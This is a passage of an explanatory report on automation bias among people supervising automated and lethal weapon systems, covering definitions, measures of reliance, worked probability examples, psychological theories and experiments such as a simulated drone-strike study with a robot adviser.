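# Automation bias and the human supervision of machines that can kill

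## What the supervisor of an automated system is asked to do

Supervising an automated system means checking what a machine reports or proposes and correcting it where it is wrong. People do this in cockpits, hospitals, power stations and cars, and armed forces do it with weapons. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do it. The failure they have studied most is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking it oneself.

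In a simple military version of the task, an air-defence officer sits at a radar screen. Software has compared the speed, height and course of an approaching object with stored profiles and marked the object as hostile with a symbol on the screen. The readings appear in a smaller window to one side. The officer has seconds to agree, refuse or wait. She may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft if she agrees and the symbol is wrong, or a missile may kill the people she is there to protect if she refuses and the symbol is right. The time pressure is realistic. The American Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had about a minute to decide, according to *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023).

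### Ways to get it wrong

If the symbol is wrong and she fires, she has made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from an automated system. Automation bias may or may not have caused it. It probably did if the side window showed the object climbing steadily away from her position and she never looked. If every reading she could have checked agreed with the symbol, she was unlucky and did about as well as anyone could have.

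Now suppose the object really is hostile and no symbol appears. The trace is on the screen, but the officer is waiting for a warning that never comes. Failing to act because the automated system gave no warning is called an omission error.

Complacency describes an officer's habits over a whole shift. A complacent officer checks the system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. She may still make no errors if the software happens to make none that night, so a count of errors is a poor measure of a crew's complacency.

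People also err by trusting their own judgement too much. After two false alarms in a week, the officer might dismiss a third marking, although the software is still more accurate than her unaided reading of the radar. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting an automated system's advice when it is likely to be better than one's own judgement. A rejection alone does not prove algorithm aversion, however. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disbelieved an early-warning system that reported incoming American missiles.

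An officer who freezes has read the symbol, believes it and has time to press the key, but under the sudden stress she does not press it. To an onlooker, she would look the same as an officer whose attention had drifted, or one who had deliberately chosen to wait five seconds for a better reading. The three cases also look the same in a log of key presses, which makes it hard to work out afterwards why a person failed to step in.

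Definitions vary more than these examples suggest. Coco, a lawyer, describes automation bias as excessive trust in a machine's determinations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour (following advice or overriding it), from trust, which is an attitude that builds up over time. It points out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time is short or the perceived risk is high. An officer with ten seconds to decide may follow a symbol she does not much trust because she has nothing better to go on. This report uses "automation bias" to refer to behaviour rather than trust.

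### Why agreeing with the machine is not itself a bias

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it. The names in the table come from Schoeffer and colleagues. The terms over-reliance and under-reliance follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure them.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
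| The advice is right | Correct adherence | Wrong overriding (under-reliance) |
| The advice is wrong | Wrong adherence (over-reliance; a commission error if the person acts on the advice) | Correct overriding |

Omission errors fit the table only if the absence of a warning counts as advice that nothing is there. The table has no separate cell for waiting.

The table shows why we can infer little from a high rate of agreement. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a system that is right seven times out of ten and a person who follows it seven times out of ten. If she follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, every final decision is right. If she follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones, only four decisions out of ten are right. Her rate of agreement is 70% in both cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues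 (2026) separated the cells in this way in an experiment on used-car prices. This allowed them to see that one display made participants follow the software more often whether or not the software was right.

There is a deeper difficulty, which is that a person who agrees with the machine may have reached the same view alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. They write the level of reliance as

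γ = Pr[ a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H ]

where y_AI is the system's recommendation, y_H is the judgement the person had formed before seeing it, and a is the final decision. So γ is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the system. Where person and system agree from the start, γ has no value at all. A person over-relies when her γ is higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same choices with the same information, and under-relies when it is lower.

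Suppose the software classifies as hostile 100 objects that the officer would have let pass on her own judgment. Of these, 80 are hostile, and nothing on her screen helps her tell which. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her best policy is to follow the software every time. She will then make 20 commission errors without being biased, because a rational decision-maker would make the same ones.

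The two mistakes are rarely equally bad when the decision is to fire. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as letting a hostile one through, following the software on all 100 objects does 200 units of harm (20 mistakes at 10 each), while refusing does 80 (80 mistakes at 1 each). She should therefore refuse every time, and any rate of following above zero is over-reliance. The software would have to be right in more than about 91% of the disputed cases before she ought to follow it. What counts as relying on the software "more than its accuracy warrants" therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

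Guo and colleagues also show that the usual way of counting can lead to opposite diagnoses of the same data. In several published studies, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the system alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers counted trial by trial, most of the loss came from following wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Guo and colleagues propose splitting the loss in two. Reliance loss is what people lose by following the system too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases, which can happen even when their overall rate of following it is perfect. Telling the officer to be more sceptical could lower her γ without making her any better at spotting the friendly aircraft.

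All of this requires knowing what the person thought before the advice arrived, which laboratories can arrange. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a two-step design in which participants make a first judgement, then see the advice and make a final decision. The paper notes that researchers can infer nothing about reliance when the first judgement already matched the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions have no such first step, because the task and the advice arrive together, and that people who have committed themselves to an answer may cling to it. The radar officer sees the object and the symbol at the same moment, so nobody can know how she would have judged the object alone.

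### Who can still stop the weapon

The consequences of the officer's failures depend on the role her commanders have given her in controlling the weapon. A weapon with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Coco gives the Phalanx, a defensive system on American warships, as an example of the second kind.

The most important difference is what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the friendly aircraft is on the screen again and the officer freezes. If the officer is in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire and the crew lives, but if the officer is on the loop, it fires. If the object is a real missile, freezing in the loop lets it through, while on the loop the weapon still fires at it. Waiting for better information has the same effect as freezing, so a supervisor on the loop who wants more time has to intervene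 to get it.

The standard terms, "commission error" and "omission error", come from settings in which the person acts, and they fit a supervisor on the loop a little awkwardly. A supervisor who lets a wrong engagement proceed has not acted on bad advice, and the system did display the target. "Missed intervention" is probably the clearest name for this error. The word "loop" can also mislead readers of the experimental literature. Schoeffer and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for any decision-maker who is free to override a recommendation, whether or not the machine would proceed if that person did nothing.

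These arrangements create three roles. An operator gives the command or the approval. A supervisor, in the strict sense, monitors the machine and can intervene. An observer sees the action but cannot change it, like an analyst who watches the video feed of a strike from another building. A person can move from one role to another within a minute. For example, an officer who approves the launch of an interceptor becomes an observer once it has left its launcher and nobody can recall it. The roles matter for the psychological evidence because causing a death, failing to prevent one and witnessing one may affect people differently.

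A decision-support system is software that recommends something, such as a target, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, makes the same distinction. Under this distinction, a weapon system that uses machine learning to find and classify a target, then presents it to an operator who decides whether to engage, is not itself autonomous, although some of its functions are.

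According to a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross that Coco quotes, a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can authorise, override, veto or deactivate them. Puscas says the interface between person and weapon is largely there to let the operator monitor the system and shut it down or take over when it goes wrong.

Decision support and autonomy are distinct on paper, but automation bias can blur the line between them. If the officer approves every symbol within two seconds, the software is in effect choosing the targets, whatever the manual says about her authority. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that over-reliance can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. How often this happens with weapons is an empirical question that can't be settled from the formal arrangement.

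### From the cockpit to the weapon

The term automation bias comes from aviation psychology. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and at San Francisco State University, and Linda Skitka, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began running experiments together on automated decision aids. Airlines and regulators were then automating flight systems because they blamed so many accidents on human error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka grants that the aids generally work but argues that they also create new kinds of error and new opportunities for it.

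Skitka's definitions of the two errors are a little narrower than those above. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when they follow the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. These definitions include part of the cause, so an operator who checked everything and was still misled would not count as having made a commission error. Her experiments could compare omission errors between people with and without an aid, because both groups can miss the same event. Commission errors had no such comparison group, because people without an aid have none to follow.

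She saw the problem this raised and asked in the same report how far anyone could establish that automation bias "is, in fact, a bias". Her participants performed better overall with the aid than without it, though they missed more of the events it failed to announce. Much of the later work on measurement, including Guo and colleagues', addresses a version of her question.

The idea of automation bias spread quickly to other fields. Skitka had already considered nuclear power stations and medical diagnosis, and by 2012 a medical informatics journal had published a systematic review of the subject. Research on complacency developed separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Puscas draws lessons about weapons from several cases of vehicle automation. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision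 Support System Interface Design*, Mary Cummings applies the idea directly to weapons control, using the shootdowns by the USS Vincennes and by Patriot batteries to argue that automated recommendations can mislead the people who act on them.

Puscas notes that most of the available research concerns automated systems, which are largely predictable, and that autonomous systems are less so. She adds that users often cannot see the difference and may face very similar problems with both. This is a reason to take the older findings on automated systems seriously, but it does not show that they apply to autonomous ones.

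### Four questions and six kinds of evidence

Judging whether a human supervisor makes a lethal machine safer requires knowing when people defer to a system that is wrong, and when they act too late or not at all. Two further questions are how approving or watching lethal machine action changes supervisors' moral judgement, and how it affects the responsibility they feel and the responsibility others assign to them.

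Very little research has looked directly at people watching a fully autonomous weapon kill. Most of what anyone can say about that case is an extension from other settings, and the extension is longer for some kinds of evidence than for others. Each kind also has a characteristic weakness:

- Theories of attention, trust and responsibility cover many settings at once, but several of them can usually explain the same error.
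- Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but the participants are often students or online volunteers, and they know that nobody will die.
- Simulator studies put people in front of realistic displays, but they tend to be small, and they pack into an hour failures that a real crew might meet once in years.
- Clinical and survey studies of drone crews reach people who have taken part in real killing, but they depend on self-report, and those crews mostly fire the weapon themselves instead of supervising one that chooses its own targets.
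- Accident investigations and wartime records concern real deaths, but investigators know the outcome before they begin, and the cases in which a supervisor quietly prevented a disaster seldom leave a file.
- Studies of blame show how people judge a supervisor in a story, which may differ from how a court, a commander or the supervisor would judge the same conduct.

Most claims of bias come from experiments. *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a blog post introducing a paper on decision theory, argues that researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if they gave participants the information needed to make a good decision. A participant who never learned how often the software fails, or the consequences of a mistake, could not know how much to rely on it.

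## Theories of why people defer or fail to act

An air-defence officer who accepts software's mistaken marking of an aircraft as hostile may have skipped the check to save effort, or may have been attending to another task. She may trust the software's judgement more than her own, or she may have stopped expecting errors after months without one. Psychologists have developed a theory around each possibility. The theories overlap, and all four could apply to the same officer at once, but they imply different remedies. The evidence comes mainly from cockpits, factories, hospitals and laboratory tasks. Applying it to weapons crews is an extrapolation, though probably a reasonable one where the job is to watch a screen and wait.

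### Four routes to deference

Mosier and Skitka's explanation assumes that people spend no more mental effort on a decision than they have to. To check a symbol, the officer must find the speed, height and course in the side window, compare them with what she knows about hostile aircraft and settle any conflict. Accepting the symbol takes almost no work and is usually right, so over time it replaces the search for evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper from Delft University of Technology, calls this the cognitive-heuristic account. Checking can add so much work that a computer aid makes performance worse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study in which this happened because operators went on making the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

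A second theory is that people check automation less often when other tasks compete for their attention. The officer also has a radio to answer and a log to keep. If she neglects the radio, somebody complains at once, whereas the software keeps running without her. She looks at the radar less and less, and eventually misses an error that occurs between glances. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. This can happen even if the officer doesn't think the software is especially capable. But competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation, because a 2017 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram with a computer's help.

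People can treat a machine as an authority before they have any experience of it. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and co-authors, described in the Delft paper, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. An explanation of why the aid might err raised their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. However, what people say about machines is a poor guide to how they use them. According to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), people reject automated aids more often than human ones while saying they prefer the automated ones.

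Institutions can also lead people to defer to a machine they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software was reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their professional risk. An officer who expects an inquiry if she overrules the software has the same reason to defer to it.

The last theory is about trust that grows through use. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which in turn shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance unless something intervenes. For example, an officer may trust the software but have no time to switch it on.

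Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust. Performance is how well the machine has worked, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. The officer learns only about performance from an uneventful hour. She sees that the software coped with the objects that came past, but learns nothing about how it would classify an airliner with a faulty transponder. Trust based on one kind of information can be volatile, which may explain why trust in automation sometimes looks solid and sometimes fragile.

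A person's trust can also match a machine's average accuracy but be too high or too low at a given moment. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and "temporal specificity" for how closely trust follows changes in the machine's ability over time. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time over a year but only 60% of the time under jamming. An officer who always trusts it at the 95% level is well calibrated on average but trusts it far too much during jamming. Her trust may also reinforce itself. The more she trusts the software, the less she checks it and the fewer of its harmless errors she notices, so its record looks better to her than it is.

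Trusting people can be better than others at noticing when a machine fails. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures when the system's reliability was constant, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

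### Where the theories disagree

Skitka and her co-authors argued in 2000 that automation bias comes from limits on how much people can process, rather than from any belief in the machine's authority. Parasuraman and Manzey, as quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues, describe both complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust". Skitka's results suggest that the two views can be partly reconciled. When contradictory information was easy to get, people's belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether they would follow it against that information. In later work the link was weak, which Skitka explained by suggesting that vigilance and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain. Effort and attention may therefore largely determine whether the officer sees the contrary reading, and trust may determine how she responds to it.

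The theories conflict more sharply over how busy a supervisor should be. According to the attention theory, a supervisor misses failures because she has too much else to do. Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, worried about people with too little to do. She cites vigilance research from 1950 as showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. The attention theory implies that commanders should take the radio away from the officer, but if Bainbridge is right, that might make things worse. Both could be right, one about heavy workloads and the other about light ones, in which case a moderate workload would be best.

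Bainbridge also gives a reason to doubt that it would be enough to bring people's trust into line with the machine's real abilities, as Lee and See hope displays and training can do. She observes that engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person therefore can't check its decisions as they happen, and can judge only whether they look broadly acceptable. On this view, an officer could know exactly how far to trust the software and still be unable to tell which of its symbols is wrong.

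None of these theories is precise enough to predict how often a given officer would miss a given failure. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* was an attempt at greater precision that used a computer to simulate the supervisor as a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the decline in monitoring, the effect of variable reliability and the effect of occasionally handing control back to the person. Reproducing these effects is a useful test of the model, but a model with different assumptions might pass it too.

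### Why a more reliable machine is harder to supervise

Automation leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that it also takes away the practice the operator needs for both.

An operator who once ran a plant by hand made small, well-timed adjustments. After months of only watching, she times them less well, and if she takes over she may make the process swing around its target. She will then struggle to tell whether the fault or her own adjustments are causing the swings. Her knowledge of the process also fades without use. Bainbridge adds that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, so those plants relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

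Operators usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. They may also learn of the problem late, because an automatic controller that keeps correcting for a fault can mask it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

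Suppose the officer sees 100 objects a shift. If the software is right 95% of the time, she meets about five errors each shift and gets regular practice at spotting them. If it is right 99.99% of the time, she meets about one error in a hundred shifts. She could serve for months without seeing one, and every shift would give her another reason to stop looking. The first failure after a long run of correct operation is therefore especially important to study. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested such failures in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, examining wrong advice and missing advice separately.

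A more reliable machine can be safer even if the officer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose she catches 80% of the first system's errors and only 10% of the second's. Over 100,000 objects, the first system makes 5,000 errors and she misses 1,000, while the second makes ten and she misses nine. The second arrangement is far safer, although she contributes almost nothing to it. The danger is that her commanders still count her as a safeguard. They may also assume that errors come one at a time, when a single fault that marks every aircraft of one type as hostile could cause all nine in an evening.

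### When deferring is the better bet

Suppose the software correctly classifies 95% of objects and the officer, judging alone, 80%. Each is as accurate on enemies as on civilians, and enemies and civilians are equally common. For either kind of object, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The software now classifies an object as an enemy, but the officer thinks it is a civilian.

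Out of 1,000 objects, 500 are enemies, and on 95 of those the software is right while she is wrong (500 × 0.95 × 0.20). The other 500 are civilians, and on 20 of those the software is wrong while she is right (500 × 0.05 × 0.80). This kind of disagreement therefore arises 115 times, and in 95 of them the object is an enemy. As a formula, with the equal base rates cancelling out:

P(enemy | software "enemy", officer "civilian") = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 83%

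If all she wants is to be right as often as possible, she should go with the software against her own judgement.

The answer depends heavily on how common enemies are. If only one object in ten is an enemy, the same disagreement arises over 19 enemies and 36 civilians in every 1,000 objects, so the chance that a disputed object is an enemy falls to about 35%. The chance falls because there are many more civilians for the software to misidentify, even though the software and the officer are as accurate as before.

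Whether an officer should defer to the software depends on the harm each error does as well as on the software's accuracy. With an 83% chance that the target is an enemy, firing kills a civilian in 20 cases out of 115, and holding fire lets an enemy through in the other 95. Firing does less harm only if a wrongful killing is less than 4.75 (95/20) times as bad as a missed enemy. An officer who considers it ten times as bad should hold fire, even though the software is probably right. If one in ten of all those assessed is an enemy, the threshold drops to 19/36, so firing would be justified only if a wrongful killing were less than about half as bad as a missed enemy.

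Independence is the least realistic assumption here. The officer and the software may both be reading the same radar, and whatever fools one may fool the other. Let *c* be the share of objects that both get wrong, the same for enemies and civilians. With equal base rates, the odds that the disputed object is an enemy are

(0.20 − *c*) / (0.05 − *c*)

If the errors are independent, *c* is 0.01 and the odds are 4.75 to 1, as found above. If *c* is 0.04, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94% that the software is right. Correlated errors thus strengthen the case for deferring when the two disagree, because the officer now shares most of the software's mistakes, so when she objects, the mistake is more likely to be hers.

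When she and the software rely on the same sensor, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. If their errors are independent, she objects to four out of five of the civilians that the software marks as enemies. With *c* at 0.04, she objects to only one in five. If one object in ten is an enemy, the chance that they are right when both call an object an enemy falls from about 89% to about 69%.

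### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by how a person handles contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person follows the machine, or fails to act because it gave no alert, without checking the available evidence. They treat this as a kind of negligence. In strong automation bias, which they treat as excessive deference, the person has taken in the evidence but follows the machine anyway.

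In both cases, the evidence must be something a person with her training could recognise as contradictory with reasonable effort. If workload or design makes this impractical, they would not call the error automation bias. This excludes many hurried approvals. On their view, an officer with two seconds for each target, and no way to check it in that time, is working in a misused system.

Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong automation bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, as strong automation bias.

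That count is open to question because it classifies choices as biased by their outcomes. The experts couldn't know in advance which recommendations were wrong, and the same reasoning may have produced both the 29 good changes and the 38 bad ones. Judging all 67 together would be fairer. Deferring made things worse slightly more often than better, which suggests mild over-reliance, but the numbers are too small to prove it.

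A reviewer of the paper raised a related objection, that deferring may be rational for a person who is unsure of herself. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that over-reliance depends on what the machine can do, not on how confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy. He knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few such people, yet he accepts its high-risk label because it has generally served him well. He does look biased, because he knows of a specific reason to discount the software in this case. The radar officer who yields to a 95% machine has no such reason. Her own judgement is also contrary evidence, but judged on accuracy, she is right to follow the machine when the base rates are equal.

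A trust game run by Klingbeil and co-authors is better evidence that strong bias exists. Players who had privately judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate chose to cooperate 6% of the time without advice, and 44% of the time after receiving advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from an expert had no significant effect. Nothing the players knew about the AI seems to justify the difference. But they were playing a game, and other experiments would have to show how professionals behave when lives are at stake.

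The distinction seems worth keeping, with the added condition that the contrary evidence should have outweighed the machine's output given the stakes. It would be hard to apply to a real case. Suppose the officer opened the side window, glanced at a climbing aircraft and fired. A log would record that she looked, but not whether she took in the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey noted in 2010 that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give the contrary information too little weight or neglect it.

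### Three explanations of doing nothing

A supervisor may also fail to stop a machine that she would have stopped on reflection, perhaps because she has lost track of the situation. Bainbridge points out that, besides the current readings, operators keep in mind predictions and half-made decisions about what to do next, which take time to build up. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act suddenly has only minimal information to act on. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise make awareness of the situation a condition for a safe handover. They add that a person can intervene only if she understands that action is needed and has the means to take it.

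Startle can keep an officer from acting even when she understands the situation. A loud alarm after hours of quiet sets off an involuntary reflex, and the stress that follows can narrow her attention, delay her response or, in the extreme case, make her freeze. If this is the main problem, a response that she has practised until it needs little thought should help. Bainbridge recommends such drilled responses for fairly fast failures, to gain time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thinks only a reliable automatic response will do. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant.

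The third explanation is that people tend to accept the default. An officer on the loop must act to stop the weapon but can let it fire by doing nothing. People often judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias (distinct from omission errors). If she stops the weapon and the missile was real, the deaths follow from her decision, but if she lets it fire and the aircraft was friendly, she can tell herself that the machine did it. This could lead her to let the weapon fire even when she is calm and fully informed.

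All three explanations predict inaction whether people are in the loop or on the loop, and the default then determines whether the weapon fires. Showing that people do nothing more often when they are on the loop is therefore not enough to tell the explanations apart. Giving the officer an extra ten seconds would reveal more. A startled officer might recover in that time. One who had lost track of the situation would probably need longer, if Bainbridge's control-room operators are any guide, and more time alone would do little for one who was reluctant to overrule the default. In a simulator, researchers can go further by stopping the exercise and asking the officer what is on the screen.

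## Experiments on following automated advice, including advice to kill

Researchers who study how often people follow a machine that is wrong usually build one designed to make errors, so that they know when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it did better. Those who had it missed events that it did not announce, and they followed recommendations that their instruments contradicted.

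In the experiment that Skitka reported to NASA, people with an aid likewise missed more of the events it failed to announce than people without it, but they did modestly better on the other events. Whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose it raises the share of announced events that a crew catches from 90% to 95%, and lowers the share of unannounced ones from 90% to 60%. The crew then catches fewer events overall only if the aid misses more than one in seven. A real aid may miss one in a thousand, but an experimenter who has only an hour with each student must make it fail more often to study what happens when it does. Experiments of this kind are good evidence that an aid causes a certain error, but it is hard to judge from them whether people are better off with it.

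### Advice that people could have checked

Some newer civilian experiments use problems that anyone can check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. Shaw and Nave predict that people who consult an AI will often adopt its answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and reasoning. They call this "cognitive surrender". They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. According to the news report *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, they also examined how time pressure and incentives affect people's willingness to hand over their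 thinking.

A person who accepts a wrong answer to such a puzzle can't blame missing information, though she may be sensibly saving effort if little depends on the result. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave regard AI as a third system of thought, as influential in decisions today as intuition and deliberation. The puzzles don't seem sufficient to establish that. Mosier and Skitka's older idea, that people accept a machine's answer because checking it takes effort, predicts the same behaviour without a third system.

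People may check automated advice more carefully when they care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts on tasks that matched their work. A few of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many of the rest used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review the advice may explain much of the bias. But the experts' knowledge, rather than their motives, may have protected them. Expertise also does not remove the problem. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists doing a familiar kind of task still changed their estimates for the worse in about 7% of assisted cases.

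### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick, for enemies, and four with a tilde, for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember which symbol it had carried, answer "enemy" or "civilian", and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

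A robot partner then gave its own opinion. Without the participant knowing, it was set to agree with her on half the trials and disagree on the other half, regardless of the correct answer. She answered again, heard the robot's reaction, and either fired a missile or withdrew. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had been right.

To make participants take the task seriously, Holbrook and colleagues showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. They also said that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so participants could not protect civilians simply by never firing. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs.

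In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 American adults online did so in 67.3% of such cases. These are percentages of cases, not of participants. When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time. Their decisions to fire or withdraw followed a similar pattern, going against their own first identification in 61.9% of the cases in which the robot disagreed in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

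When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Accuracy over the whole task fell less, to roughly 63% and 53%, because the robot disagreed on only half the trials and accuracy hardly changed on the others.

Some of the reversals were improvements, because the robot was sometimes right. The published figures allow an estimate of how many were not. Let *a* be the share of first answers that were right, *R* the share that participants reversed after a disagreement, and *F* the share of final answers that were right. If first answers were as accurate on these trials as on the rest, the share of cases in which a participant gave up a right answer is

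(*a* + *R* − *F*) / 2

For the first experiment, this is (0.721 + 0.583 − 0.538) / 2, or 0.383. Participants therefore gave up about 53% of their right answers (0.383 / 0.721) when the robot contradicted them. In the second experiment, they gave up about 70%.

By the same method, the undergraduates gave up about 72% of their wrong answers, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The online sample gave up about 62% of its wrong answers, a smaller share than of its right ones. This does not fit Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model, in which people in both experiments held on to right answers more firmly than wrong ones. The second experiment is therefore weak evidence that people resist bad advice better than good.

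The robot's body made little difference. A life-size robot in the room swayed the undergraduates no more than the same robot projected on a screen. In Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment, participants reversed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, 68.9% with a talking box with cameras, and 65.1% when the same box gave its opinions as text. Conversation may therefore add a little to a machine's influence, and a human shape apparently adds almost nothing. Showing an officer a machine's advice as plain text would do very little to reduce its influence.

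People changed their minds more readily after identifying a target as "enemy" than after identifying one as "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less open to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to refrain. That would be somewhat reassuring, but the difference would only be one of degree.

### Was it reasonable to follow the robot?

Given what participants knew, following the robot may have been reasonable, although Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust and the robot's random advice certainly deserved less trust than it got. The photographs were gone, so participants could check the robot only against their memory. On average, they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. The robot had told them that it could process this kind of image, and it had agreed with the undergraduates in their practice trial. In the second experiment,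 people rated the robot's ability to do the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

Holbrook and colleagues observe that participants might have guessed that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty, but this would have been hard to do. If we read a confidence of 55 as roughly a 55% chance of being right, a participant would have expected even a perfect robot to disagree with her about five times in 12, and the random robot disagreed six times. Without feedback, she had almost no way to discover that it was useless. Commanders should not expect an officer to discover that an untested aid is useless if they never tell her how its past advice turned out.

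Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also followed it more. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people changed their minds because they thought the robot competent, not just to conform. But people gave these ratings after the task, and some might have called the robot intelligent to justify having deferred to it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) avoided this problem by surveying people's attitudes to AI a week before the task, so their answers could not have been attempts to justify what they did in it. The task was a seemingly unrelated job, copying greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. It came with suggestions that looked like an AI's but that the researchers had altered by hand, and 2,784 people completed it.

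### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They first had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds, they had seven or ten seconds, and part or all of a feature was hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

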